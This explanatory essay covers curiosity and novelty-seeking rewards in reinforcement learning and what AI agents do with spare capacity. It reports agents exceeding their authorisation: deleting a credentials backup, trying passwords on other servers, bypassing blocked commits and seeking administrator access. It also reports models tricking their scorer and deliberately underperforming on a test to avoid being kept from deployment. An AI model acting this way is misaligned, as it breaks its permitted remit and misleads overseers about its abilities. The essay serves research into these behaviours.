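# What curious AI agents do with spare capacity: novelty drives, boredom and unsanctioned activity

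## The question: spare capacity, open-ended motivation and the limits of a task

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and using the results to choose its next action. People usually give an agent a task, some time, a computing budget and a set of tools, and the task may need far less than they supply. Suppose a company gives an agent an eight-hour budget to merge duplicate records and repair malformed dates in a customer database, and the agent finishes in twenty minutes. Its spare capacity is the remaining seven hours and forty minutes, along with a working database password, a command line and any ability the job did not need.

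The agent may stop, or it may check its work again, go through tables nobody mentioned, rewrite the program that produced the bad dates, or try the password on other machines. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built learning systems that seek out novelty for its own sake. An agent with a similar tendency would have something to do with the seven hours that is unrelated to customers. Do present agents have such a tendency, and would it lead them to do things nobody authorised?

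Agents have already failed at small versions of the tidying job. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to clean up a directory of five files: two project files, two pieces of trash, and an old backup with the only copy of some production credentials. The job was to delete the trash, but three of the four agents also deleted the backup. An agent that deletes one file too many could be overdoing the job or misunderstanding it, and the result gives no reason to call it restless. Distinguishing these explanations requires defining some terms.

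### Agents, rewards and harnesses

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent acts, its environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of those numbers. Task reward is the reward for doing the assigned job. Intrinsic reward is a number the agent computes from its own experience, such as how much an observation surprised it.

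Some tasks could go on forever. Others, which Murphy calls episodic, end in a terminal state, where the system stays and receives no further reward. Designers also often discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor below 1 for every step the agent takes to reach it. With a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in fifteen steps, and about 0.84 to one that takes seventeen. The agent therefore does better by finishing early, but gets no reward for anything it does with the time it saves.

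Most agents that companies now deploy are language-model agents. A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), its jobs include controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it keeps its notes, how much it may spend and when it may stop. The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. When Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several harnesses, it overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one and 27.7% in another.

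(A deployed language-model agent usually collects no reward while it works. Rewards shaped its policy during training, and what is left is a set of tendencies. To say that such an agent is "after" novelty is shorthand for how the trained policy behaves.)

### Five ways to have capacity left over

The database agent has spare time because it finished its task. In many harnesses it could not use that time, since the loop ends when the model reports that it is done. It could use the time if the harness kept calling the model, or if the model was slow to report. An instruction to "tidy" has no clear end point, so an agent could keep finding disorder for the full eight hours without ever leaving its task.

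By contrast, an agent with no task has no goal to pursue too far. Its behavior must come from its prompt or its training, so Szeider (2025) could use this condition in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* to look for a model's default habits.

When a task is blocked or impossible, the agent still has a goal and a budget but no permitted way to reach the goal. This seems the most likely of the five cases to produce rule-breaking. *ScopeBench* (2026) consists of 30 security exercises, each designed so that the agent can reach the goal only by crossing a stated boundary. It treats the resulting violation rates as an upper bound on how often the same agents would break the rules if a permitted route existed. The pattern has also appeared outside benchmarks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the OpenAI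 agents behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reports that those that first went looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks.

An agent that is waiting, for example for a long computation or a person's approval, still has a task to return to, so it will probably favour small activities it can drop at any moment. But an agent waiting for approval also has time to find out whether anything stops it from proceeding without approval. This is a form of boundary probing, which means testing what the environment forbids or fails to prevent.

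Finally, the task may be far too easy, which leaves the agent with spare ability. Measuring time won't reveal this, because the agent's log looks like steady work. If the spare ability shows up anywhere, it will be in how the agent does the work, as when an agent with forty dates to repair writes a general date-parsing library.

Evidence from one of these situations doesn't apply well to the others. A high violation rate on impossible tasks is weak evidence about how an agent behaves after it has succeeded, and what a model does when it has no task may never occur in a harness that shuts down on completion.

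### Motivation without feelings

Psychologists call people intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is "inherently enjoyable", a definition that *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) quotes. Nobody knows how to check whether a program enjoys anything, so a definition that doesn't depend on enjoyment is more useful here. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats a motivation as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. In that sense, a chess program has a motivation to protect its king, whether or not it feels anything.

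Open-ended motivation is a tendency to seek novelty, learning or control that completing any one task does not satisfy. In 2009 the robotics researchers Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan divided intrinsic motivations by whether behaviour can settle, a distinction that *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) takes up. A homeostatic motivation has a fixed point where there is nothing left to do, as when a thermostat set to twenty degrees has brought the room to that temperature. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) classes curiosity as heterostatic, meaning that it has no stable fixed point. This makes sense because learning a thing makes it less new.

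That classification doesn't fit all curiosity. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) survey work on specific curiosity, the desire for one particular piece of information, and list ceasing when satisfied as one of its properties. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had earlier contrasted this kind of exploration with diversive exploration, which relieves boredom or raises stimulation and doesn't seek a particular answer. If the database agent looks into why one column is empty, finds the reason and stops, it has shown curiosity that isn't open-ended.

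The two can combine, though. Ady and colleagues imagine a reader who finishes a gripping novel and goes straight back to the bookshop for another. The reader gets an answer to every question in each book, but their taste for situations that raise questions grows with every visit. An agent built this way would finish every inquiry it started and still always have a reason to start another. An observer would have to watch it across many tasks to detect this, because any single inquiry would look finite.

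### Off-task and unsanctioned

Suppose the database agent does carry on. One can ask whether the activity serves the assigned task; if not, it is off-task. One can also ask whether it falls within the agent's remit, meaning what its instructions and permissions allow; if not, it is unsanctioned. The answers vary independently:

- Allowed and off-task: the instructions let the agent read technical manuals in leftover time, and it spends an hour on the manual of a system the company does not own.
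- Forbidden and off-task: the agent tries its password on the payroll server, gets in and browses. Nothing there bears on customer records.
- Forbidden but in service of the task: the last duplicates sit in a table that the instructions put off limits. The agent unlocks the table and merges them.

An agent can have a working login for a system it isn't allowed to use. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that platforms grant permissions by role, and roles are broad and change slowly, while the tasks people assign can change hourly. An agent will therefore often have access to far more than its task covers.

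Instructions can also leave the limits of a task unclear. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sorts actions into the requested core, necessary collateral, scope expansion and destructive shortcuts. In the database, merging duplicates is core and rebuilding an index afterwards is probably collateral. Rewriting the billing program is scope expansion, and dropping a table because it fails a check is a destructive shortcut. The scheme gives an agent more latitude when the request is vague. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) give an extreme example, in which a researcher hands an agent some data and asks it to "find me something interesting". Almost nothing the agent did within that data would count as off-task.

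Published rates mostly concern whether agents stayed within their remit. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and in 1.5% of all runs they did so without completing the task. Those 1.5% don't necessarily show forbidden, off-task activity, because an agent can break a rule for the sake of its task and still fail. User complaints have the same limit. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classes 498 user reports, 7.5% of its total, as "unsanctioned scope expansion", which records that the agent exceeded its scope but not why.

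### Four causes of the same act

Suppose that at minute forty the database agent opens the payroll tables and reads them one by one. At least four causes could produce much the same log: a drive for novelty or learning, pursuit of the task beyond its limits, a habit or role learned from training text, or a misread instruction (or a request from another agent).

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, use the term "unsanctioned behaviour" rather than "misaligned behaviour" because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values differ from people's, and their observations often permit other explanations. To distinguish between these explanations, they vary twelve features of the setting independently, run the models under many combinations, and use a regression to estimate how much each feature shifts the behaviour. *Model Incrimination* uses a similar procedure,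 in which investigators first read the model's written reasoning for hypotheses and then alter the environment to test them. In the case of the payroll tables, the four causes would produce different responses to such changes.

If novelty is the cause, the agent's behaviour should depend on how familiar the tables are. An experimenter could offer two sets of tables, equally useless for the task, one of which the agent has already read. A preference for the unread set would be evidence of a novelty drive. The evidence would be stronger if the agent read less as the contents became predictable, moved on to the next unfamiliar thing, and did the same in unrelated jobs. Confirming that the customer database is finished and accepted should make little difference. Information-seeking alone would not show a novelty drive, because an agent may want the information for another purpose. Wijk and colleagues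 found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked so that they could trick it.

If overextended pursuit of the task is the cause, that last test should give the opposite result, and the payroll reading should stop once the agent learns that its work has passed. It should also decrease when someone opens a permitted route to the same end. Anthropic investigated security incidents that involved its Claude models and named one recurring problem "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which is a severe form of this cause. Varying the difficulty of the task also helps identify the cause, which may be an unexpected one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a code library, but existing errors in the library blocked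 the commit. In 13% of runs the model got round the block against its instructions. The rate fell smoothly as the experimenters reduced the number of errors, and the investigation attributed the behaviour to a disposition to avoid effort, which is not on the list of four.

If the behaviour comes from a learned habit or role, it should change with the framing. An experiment could test this by keeping the tables, the task and the rules the same, but describing the setting as a live company in one version and a puzzle in the other. The same essay cites work on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often treats its surroundings as a puzzle to crack by unconventional means or as a simulation without consequences. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously on puzzles, but most of the cheating disappeared when it had a human opponent. This explanation overlaps with the novelty hypothesis, because human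 writing is full of curious explorers and a model may have learned to play one. The test would be whether the model still prefers the unfamiliar when the framing is dull.

If a behaviour disappears once an instruction is clarified, that is a sign that the model had misread the instruction. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya, describes models that deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would keep them from deployment. This looked like self-preservation, but the prompt also contained a sentence that a model could take as a request to score low. When Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and made the passage on consequences less prominent, the rate of underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2% for DeepSeek R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3. The influence of a request from another agent can be tested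 in a similar way, by deleting the message and running the case again. In another of their set-ups, a note from an earlier copy of the model supplied both a forbidden action and a reason for it. While the note was there, nobody could tell whether the model would have come up with either on its own.

Clarifying an instruction is different from adding a prohibition. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from their prompts, the share of Claude Code runs that overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Agents without the statement may have misjudged what the user wanted, but curious or overzealous agents that obey clear rules would produce the same results. To test for misreading alone, an experimenter would have to make the purpose of the job clearer without mentioning the payroll tables.

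## How curiosity, novelty and control are turned into rewards

To predict what a novelty drive would do among the payroll tables, one has to decide what counts as new and how much a new thing is worth. Reinforcement-learning researchers could not leave this vague, because a training algorithm needs a number at every step. Most of them start from the same sum:

rₜ = eₜ + β·iₜ

Training aims to increase the total reward at each step t, rₜ = eₜ + βiₜ, where eₜ is the task (or "extrinsic") reward, iₜ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets the weight of iₜ relative to eₜ. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses this form, while others leave out β and scale iₜ directly.

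Making β small, say 0.01, is a weaker safeguard than it looks. When eₜ is zero whatever the agent does, actions differ only in iₜ, and 0.01·iₜ ranks them exactly as iₜ does. This happens before an agent finds its first task reward. It can also happen after the last one, which the next section covers.

Researchers add iₜ mainly to help agents reach that first reward. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) put agents in a nine-room 3D maze that gave a single point for finding a vest. When the vest was about 270 steps away by the best route, agents with only the task reward scored 0%, while those with a curiosity reward scored 100%.

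### Prediction error

The oldest scheme pays the agent for being wrong. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, gave a learning system a world model, a component that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The system earned a reward whenever the prediction missed. The usual modern form is the squared error:

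iₜ = ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁‖²

Here xₜ₊₁ is the next observation as a list of numbers, x̂ₜ₊₁ is the model's prediction of it, and the bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The model learns from its errors, so the reward for visiting a place usually shrinks with each visit, and the agent moves on to something it can't predict yet.

With camera images this goes wrong quickly. Pathak and colleagues imagine an agent watching leaves in a breeze. No model can say where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves have no bearing on anything it can do. Their remedy uses two networks. One sees the picture before and after an action and has to guess the action. To do this it boils each picture down to a set of features, φ, and it has no incentive to keep anything unconnected with the agent's actions. The other network predicts the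 next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

iₜ = (η/2)·‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where s is the state the agent sees and η is a scaling factor. When the researchers replaced 40% of the picture with static, this agent still got a perfect score in the maze, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with no reward from the game at all, it crossed over 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying cut off the supply of new scenery. It got no further than a pit 38% of the way along, which takes a precise run of 15 to 20 key presses to clear.

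### Fifty-four environments without a task

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated-robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals too much about the task. For example, an agent that gets one point for every step it stays alive will score well at Breakout without any curiosity. Without that signal, dying only returned the agent to the opening screen. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they could already predict that screen and so earned little reward for seeing it.

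Most of the game scores rose, although the researchers never used them in training. Curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 67% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features and the way of counting. In Breakout, each run of hits left a more complicated pattern of bricks, so playing well kept the screen surprising. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A four-legged robot developed something like a walk, and a paddle learned to intercept and strike two balls. When two curious agents played each other at Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours.

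In Pong against the built-in opponent, a curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off. The agent was maximising bounces rather than points, and it scored only as far as getting more bounces required.

Burda and colleagues attribute the good scores to game design. Designers guide players through a game in stages, so playing well tends to lead to something new. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, novelty and good play did not coincide, and curious agents could do worse than random ones. This explanation seems right, but it limits what the study implies for agents at work, because a company's file server is not arranged so that the next interesting folder is also the next useful one.

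### The noisy TV

The leaves in the breeze are a mild case of the noisy-TV problem. Suppose an agent's reward equals its prediction error, and it is in a building with a corridor and a television showing static. For simplicity, the static is one pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random.

1. On the first visit to the corridor, the model predicts badly and the agent earns, say, 0.9.
2. The model learns. Later visits pay 0.4, then 0.1, then almost nothing.
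3. For the pixel, the best possible prediction is 0.5. It misses by 0.5 every time, so the television pays 0.25 on every visit, for ever.
4. By the third visit the television pays more than the corridor, and eventually more than everything else the agent has learned to predict. Training moves the policy towards the television, and no amount of further learning lowers the payment.

The model in this story has nothing wrong with it. Even a perfect model would leave the agent in front of the screen.

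The features that Pathak and colleagues use can filter out this television because the agent has no influence over it. But suppose the agent holds the remote control and each press brings up a random channel. The change of picture now helps the network guess that the agent pressed the button, so training favors features that include the picture. The next channel is still unpredictable, so the agent can produce its own surprises at any time by pressing the button.

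The games in the large-scale study had not exposed this problem, so Burda and colleagues built a test for it. They started with a nine-room maze that had a reward in the farthest room. Agents without curiosity never reached the reward, while curious agents learned to reach it almost every time. The researchers then added a TV and an action that changed its channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the reward consistently when the run was long enough.

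An environment can contain a noisy TV without anyone putting it there. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a second paper from an overlapping team, describes an agent rewarded for prediction error that ended up moving back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked rooms and distant rewards. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so at the boundary the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it across. A command line offers a similar source of noise, since one short command will print random bytes until the agent stops it.

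### Visit counts and random networks

Another approach pays for novelty directly. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a common choice is

iₜ = 1/√n(s)

The agent gets a reward of 1 for its first visit to a state, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth, which draws it towards the states it has visited least. This works when there are few enough states to list. In a video game, almost every screen differs from every other by at least a few pixels, so most states are counted only once. Static is worse, because every frame is a state the agent has never seen.

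Random network distillation replaces the count with a strange sort of exam. A target network f, with random weights that never change, turns each observation x into a list of meaningless numbers. A predictor network f̂ trains on the observations the agent has collected and tries to reproduce those numbers. The reward is its error:

iₜ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is low on observations like those it has trained on and high on others, so it roughly indicates how many similar observations the predictor has seen. Burda and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples grew. The predictor's targets are arbitrary, but each is fixed by the current observation alone, so the predictor never has to guess a random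 outcome.

In Montezuma's Revenge the method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and 400 for a similar agent with a prediction-error bonus. With no task reward, the agent still consistently found more than half of the level's 24 rooms. The researchers let intrinsic reward carry over after "game over", but not task reward. An agent that died therefore lost the rest of that game's points but could still find novelty in later games. If task reward had carried over too, an agent could have collected some early points, died on purpose and started again.

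*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two weaknesses in the method. The random network needs careful initialisation, and the predictor eventually generalises so well that the reward disappears. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution. The method also favours immediate rewards over later ones. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six locked doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the last room is behind two of the doors. To reach it, an agent has to leave two easier doors shut. The novelty-seeking agent almost never did, because opening the nearest door always brought a reward sooner.

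### Learning progress

Schmidhuber saw early on that rewarding error would trap an agent wherever the world is random. The cure in Schmidhuber (1991), *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, was to pay for improvement:

iₜ = error before learning − error after learning

In the television example, the reward for the corridor is now 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, then 0.3, then about 0.1, while the reward for the static is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The agent gets no reward for what it already knows or can never know, only for what it can currently learn. In a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, an agent built on this principle reduced its model's errors up to ten times faster than random exploration did. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) developed a related system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*.

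Whether something is "learnable" depends on the agent's model. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* gives the digits of π as an example. A short program generates all of them, but they look like noise to a learner that only tracks statistics. An agent with a weak model would ignore a puzzle that would occupy a stronger agent for hours, so a more capable agent with the same drive should find more things worth exploring.

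The other catch is cost. Measuring progress properly means keeping the old model and testing both versions on the same data, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to do it at scale. Hou and colleagues offer one, which they call learning progress monitoring. Instead of keeping the old world model, they train a second network, g, to predict how wrong it would have been:

iₜ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

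where oₜ is the observation, aₜ the action and εₜ the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error. The use of an expected error matters. If the agent compared itself with a single earlier model, the reward could come out negative even though it had learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that with the expectation, and under some simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gained.

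Their most telling test uses MountainCar, a standard toy problem about driving a car out of a valley. They gave the agent a remote control that freezes the car and fills the agent's observations with random numbers. They measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
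|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The bottom row shows a clear collapse. The win in the top row is less certain, because the new method leads model disagreement by six points while its own results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.6. Without noise, it ranked fifth of the seven methods tested.

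Other tests gave similar results. In a task with one predictable and one random sequence of digit images, the learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. A rival method designed to discount noise took about 400 steps and favoured the random sequence until then, while a method based on similarity to past observations favoured it throughout. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, the learning-progress agent visited 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when idling brought up random pictures, more than any other agent in both cases. Without noise, a rival visited slightly more states.

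In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress reward shrank as the agent exhausted the rooms it could reach, then spiked after about 20 million steps when it entered a region it had never seen. An agent with this kind of reward can therefore appear to have finished exploring when it has only run out of new places it can reach.

### Empowerment

None of these rewards pays for being able to do things. Empowerment does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general measure of an agent's control over its world, as the agent itself perceives it:

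E = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions and S is the agent's sensor reading n steps later. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits of information that the reading gives about which actions the agent took. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions.

If an agent has a panel of four buttons and each reliably lights a different lamp, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, the agent can produce only three distinguishable results, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the lamps come on at random whatever the agent presses, its empowerment is zero. Similarly, a remote control that jumps to a random channel gives at most one bit, because the agent can only choose whether to press it, while one with eight working channel buttons gives three. An agent seeking empowerment would ignore random noise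 and look for controls with more distinguishable effects.

Empowerment draws an agent towards situations where it has more options. Klyubin and colleagues compare it to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, and the number of available moves in the board game Othello. They say an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to parts of the world where its actions have reliable effects, or by changing its own sensors and actuators. In their 2005 experiments, they used the second method, evolving sensors and actuators for a simulated agent. Later researchers used empowerment to drive exploration in reinforcement learning.

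Empowerment doesn't depend on whether the agent's control is useful. In a world without light, an agent that can produce a flash and see it gets a higher score, even if the flash does no good. Control that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. Exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible, since ten possible actions over six steps make a million sequences. Empowerment also need not fade with familiarity. A curious agent gets less reward from a file it has already read, but a key that still works gives an agent as much empowerment as it did on the first day.

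### Goals the agent sets for itself

An agent can also invent targets and reward itself for getting better at hitting them. A typology by Oudeyer and Kaplan, which *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises, calls such rewards competence-based and files prediction rewards under knowledge. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes algorithms that estimate the probability p(g) of achieving a goal g. Some generate high motivation when p(g) is low, which could be written iₜ = 1 − p(g). Others do so while p(g) is rising:

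iₜ = p(g) now − p(g) earlier

Rewarding an agent for attempting goals it usually fails at creates another version of the noisy TV problem. The agent will attempt an impossible goal forever, because p(g) stays at zero and the reward stays at 1. Rewarding increases in p(g) fixes this for the same reason that rewarding learning progress stops an agent from watching static: there is no improvement to reward. The choice of goals remains a problem, because neither formula limits the agent to goals that anyone would approve.

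Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber built an early system in which two modules could each propose a small program to run as an experiment and bet intrinsic reward on the outcome. If the other module accepted the bet, the system ran the program and transferred the reward from the loser to the winner. Each module was therefore rewarded for finding experiments whose results the other predicted incorrectly.

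### The same office network under each drive

The database agent from the earlier example has seven hours and forty minutes left. In this version of the example, unlike most deployed agents, it computes one of these rewards and keeps learning as it works. Its network has a log that records new random session keys every second, a shared drive full of files it has never opened, an undocumented file format from an old billing program, and an administrator role it does not hold.

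| Drive | Random keys | Unread files | Old file format | Administrator role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Pay for ever | Pay while they surprise | Pays until predictable | Pays through the new data behind it |
| Visit counts | Pay, since each key is new | Pay most on first opening | Pays for opening, not for decoding | Pays through the unvisited files behind it |
| Random network distillation | Pay until they look familiar | Pay if they look unfamiliar | Pays until it looks familiar | Pays through unfamiliar data behind it |
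| Learning progress | Soon pay nothing | Pay until the layouts repeat | Pays for as long as decoding advances | Pays if the data behind it is learnable |
| Empowerment | Pay almost nothing | Pay for being available to open | Pays if decoding allows new actions | Pays directly, even if unused |
| Self-set goals (rising success) | Pay nothing | Depend on the goal | Pays while attempts improve | Pays while attempts improve |

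None of the formulas has a term for what the agent is permitted to do. A file the agent may not read has a visit count of zero, like any other unread file. This hardly matters at first, because there are plenty of permitted files to read and the nearest folder gives a reward soonest. Once the agent has been through the shared drive, though, the only files that still earn the full reward are locked. An agent rewarded by visit counts should therefore have more incentive to get into locked files the more spare time it has.

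A learning-progress agent might start probing boundaries sooner. An access-control system returns different errors for different requests, so the agent's model of it improves with every attempt, and the agent could earn reward even if it never got in. The same is true of an agent that sets its own goals if opening the locked folder becomes one of them, at least while its attempts are getting better. Both agents would soon stop earning reward from a system that never let them in and always returned the same error.

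An agent rewarded for empowerment doesn't have to run out of anything before it seeks more access. If it can open any of 1,000 distinguishable files in one step, its empowerment is about 10 bits, and a role that lets it open a million raises that to about 20. Because empowerment measures what the agent could do, the agent is rewarded as soon as it holds the role. The log of its seven hours might show one change of permissions and hardly any files opened.

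## What an agent does once its task stops paying

Whether a run continues after the task is done matters a great deal for an agent with an intrinsic reward. In some harnesses, the database agent's run continues after it delivers the cleaned records, so it has spare time whatever it does. In others, delivery ends the run, so the agent can get spare time only by putting off the delivery.

### If the run continues

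An agent trained on a mixture of task reward eₜ and intrinsic reward iₜ prefers the course of action with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ(eₜ + β·iₜ)

where γ is the discount factor. After delivery eₜ is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent is in the same position as one that has yet to find its first task reward, and a small β ranks its options just as a large one would. Suppose that opening unread folders for the rest of the day would bring a discounted total of 40 in intrinsic reward, and that sitting idle would bring 1. With β = 0.001, the agent compares 0.04 with 0.001 and still opens the folders.

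A small β does help if something else in the reward still varies after the task is done. For example, if every command reduced task reward by 0.005, a folder with an intrinsic reward of 1 would be worth opening at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.001. Training is also imprecise, so a very small reward may have little effect on the policy. But if commands carry no penalty and the agent has learned to respond to novelty, neither effect gives it a reason to stop.

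Burda and colleagues trained agents with a random-network novelty bonus to play Montezuma's Revenge. Once an agent had collected all the task reward it reliably knew how to get, it often started playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these situations are hard to reach, so the agent experiences them less often than safe ones. If so, the agent was drawn to them because they were rare, not because they were dangerous. The researchers observed this by watching the agents play and gave no counts, but it is the closest thing in the games literature to an agent with spare time.

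The same behaviour appeared in Pitfall!, where the agent never found any positive task reward. Its average score was −3, compared with 0 for an agent without the bonus.

Curiosity can also lead an agent to stop doing useful work that has become routine. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on novelty alone, the agents picked up keys and other objects that gave access to new rooms, which raised their game scores. Once those interactions became repetitive, the reward gave the agents no incentive to continue, and their scores were not consistently high.

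### If finishing ends the run

Now suppose that delivering the database pays 10 and ends the run, while exploring pays b per step. (Here b is β·iₜ, so the size of β matters again.) An agent that delivers now gets 10. One that explores for a single step and then delivers gets b + 10γ. Waiting is therefore better when

b + 10γ > 10, or b > 10(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is how much one step of delay reduces the value of the delivery. Let b, the reward for a step of exploring, be 0.05. At γ = 0.99, a step of delay reduces the delivery's value by 0.1, which is more than b, so the agent delivers at once. At γ = 0.999, the reduction is only 0.01, so the agent explores instead. The comparison is the same at every later step, so it never delivers. Exploring forever is worth 0.05/0.001 = 50, five times as much as delivering.

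Novelty usually wears off, though. If b starts at 0.05 and halves every 100 steps, then at γ = 0.999 the agent explores for 100·log₂5 ≈ 232 steps, until b has fallen to 0.01, and then delivers. Its discounted total is about 13.3 instead of 10, although the delay reduces the value of the delivery to 7.9.

| Discount factor | Cost of one step's delay | If b stays at 0.05 | If b halves every 100 steps |
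|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | Delivers at once | Delivers at once |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | Never delivers | Delivers after about 232 steps |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | Never delivers | Delivers after about 564 steps |

So a reward that is harmless in an agent with a short horizon can dominate an equally curious agent with a long one. This is a problem because developers want long horizons for long tasks. Fading makes it much milder. If b halves every 100 steps, making the horizon ten times longer adds only about 332 steps to the delay.

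How reassuring this is depends on which reward is fading. The reward from a single folder fades quickly as the folder becomes familiar, but b is the best reward available anywhere the agent can go, and a live company network produces new material all day, so b may stay high. Some intrinsic rewards, such as empowerment or prediction error when the agent watches static, need not fade at all. *Self-supervised network distillation* notes the opposite weakness in the random-network bonus, which fades to nothing. An agent driven by that bonus might deliver while there was still plenty left to find.

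Two variations change the answer. An agent that doesn't discount and has a fixed deadline loses nothing by waiting, so any b above zero keeps it exploring until the last moment at which it can still deliver. Its manager would see an eight-hour budget fully used and a job handed in on time. An agent that goes straight on to another job with just as much novelty gains nothing by dragging out this one, since it can collect b per step either way and might as well take the 10 first.

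Burda and colleagues gave task reward and novelty separate discount factors, which provides some evidence on horizons. Raising the task's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but raising novelty's factor to 0.999 as well made them worse. These results fit the arithmetic only loosely, because a game over did not cut off future novelty in their set-up. The agents therefore had less reason to delay a game over than the database agent has to delay delivery.

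### How often curiosity costs task reward

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested how often a novelty bonus interferes with the task. They began with a small map where a goal at the top gave a reward of 1 for each step the agent spent there. A corridor along the bottom contained dots that moved to new random positions in every episode, so it stayed novel. The agent could see only a five-by-five-pixel patch. Across five training runs, agents with the random-network bonus were distracted by the corridor and collected less reward than agents trained on task reward alone.

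The researchers then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs for each method on each game. They estimated the probability that a curious agent would outscore a task-only one at 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52, so curiosity gave no clear advantage or disadvantage overall. Its effect on some individual games was large. The curiosity bonus helped enormously in Montezuma's Revenge, where task reward is hard to find, and hurt badly in James Bond, where task reward is easier to find.

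The researchers tried several curiosity weights on a subset of games, and none was consistently good. A weight that made the two rewards about equal in size improved the curious agent's score in James Bond and lowered it in Yars' Revenge. In James Bond, a large weight even worked better than a small one, although curiosity at the default weight had hurt performance. Lowering β is therefore not a reliable fix, even during training.

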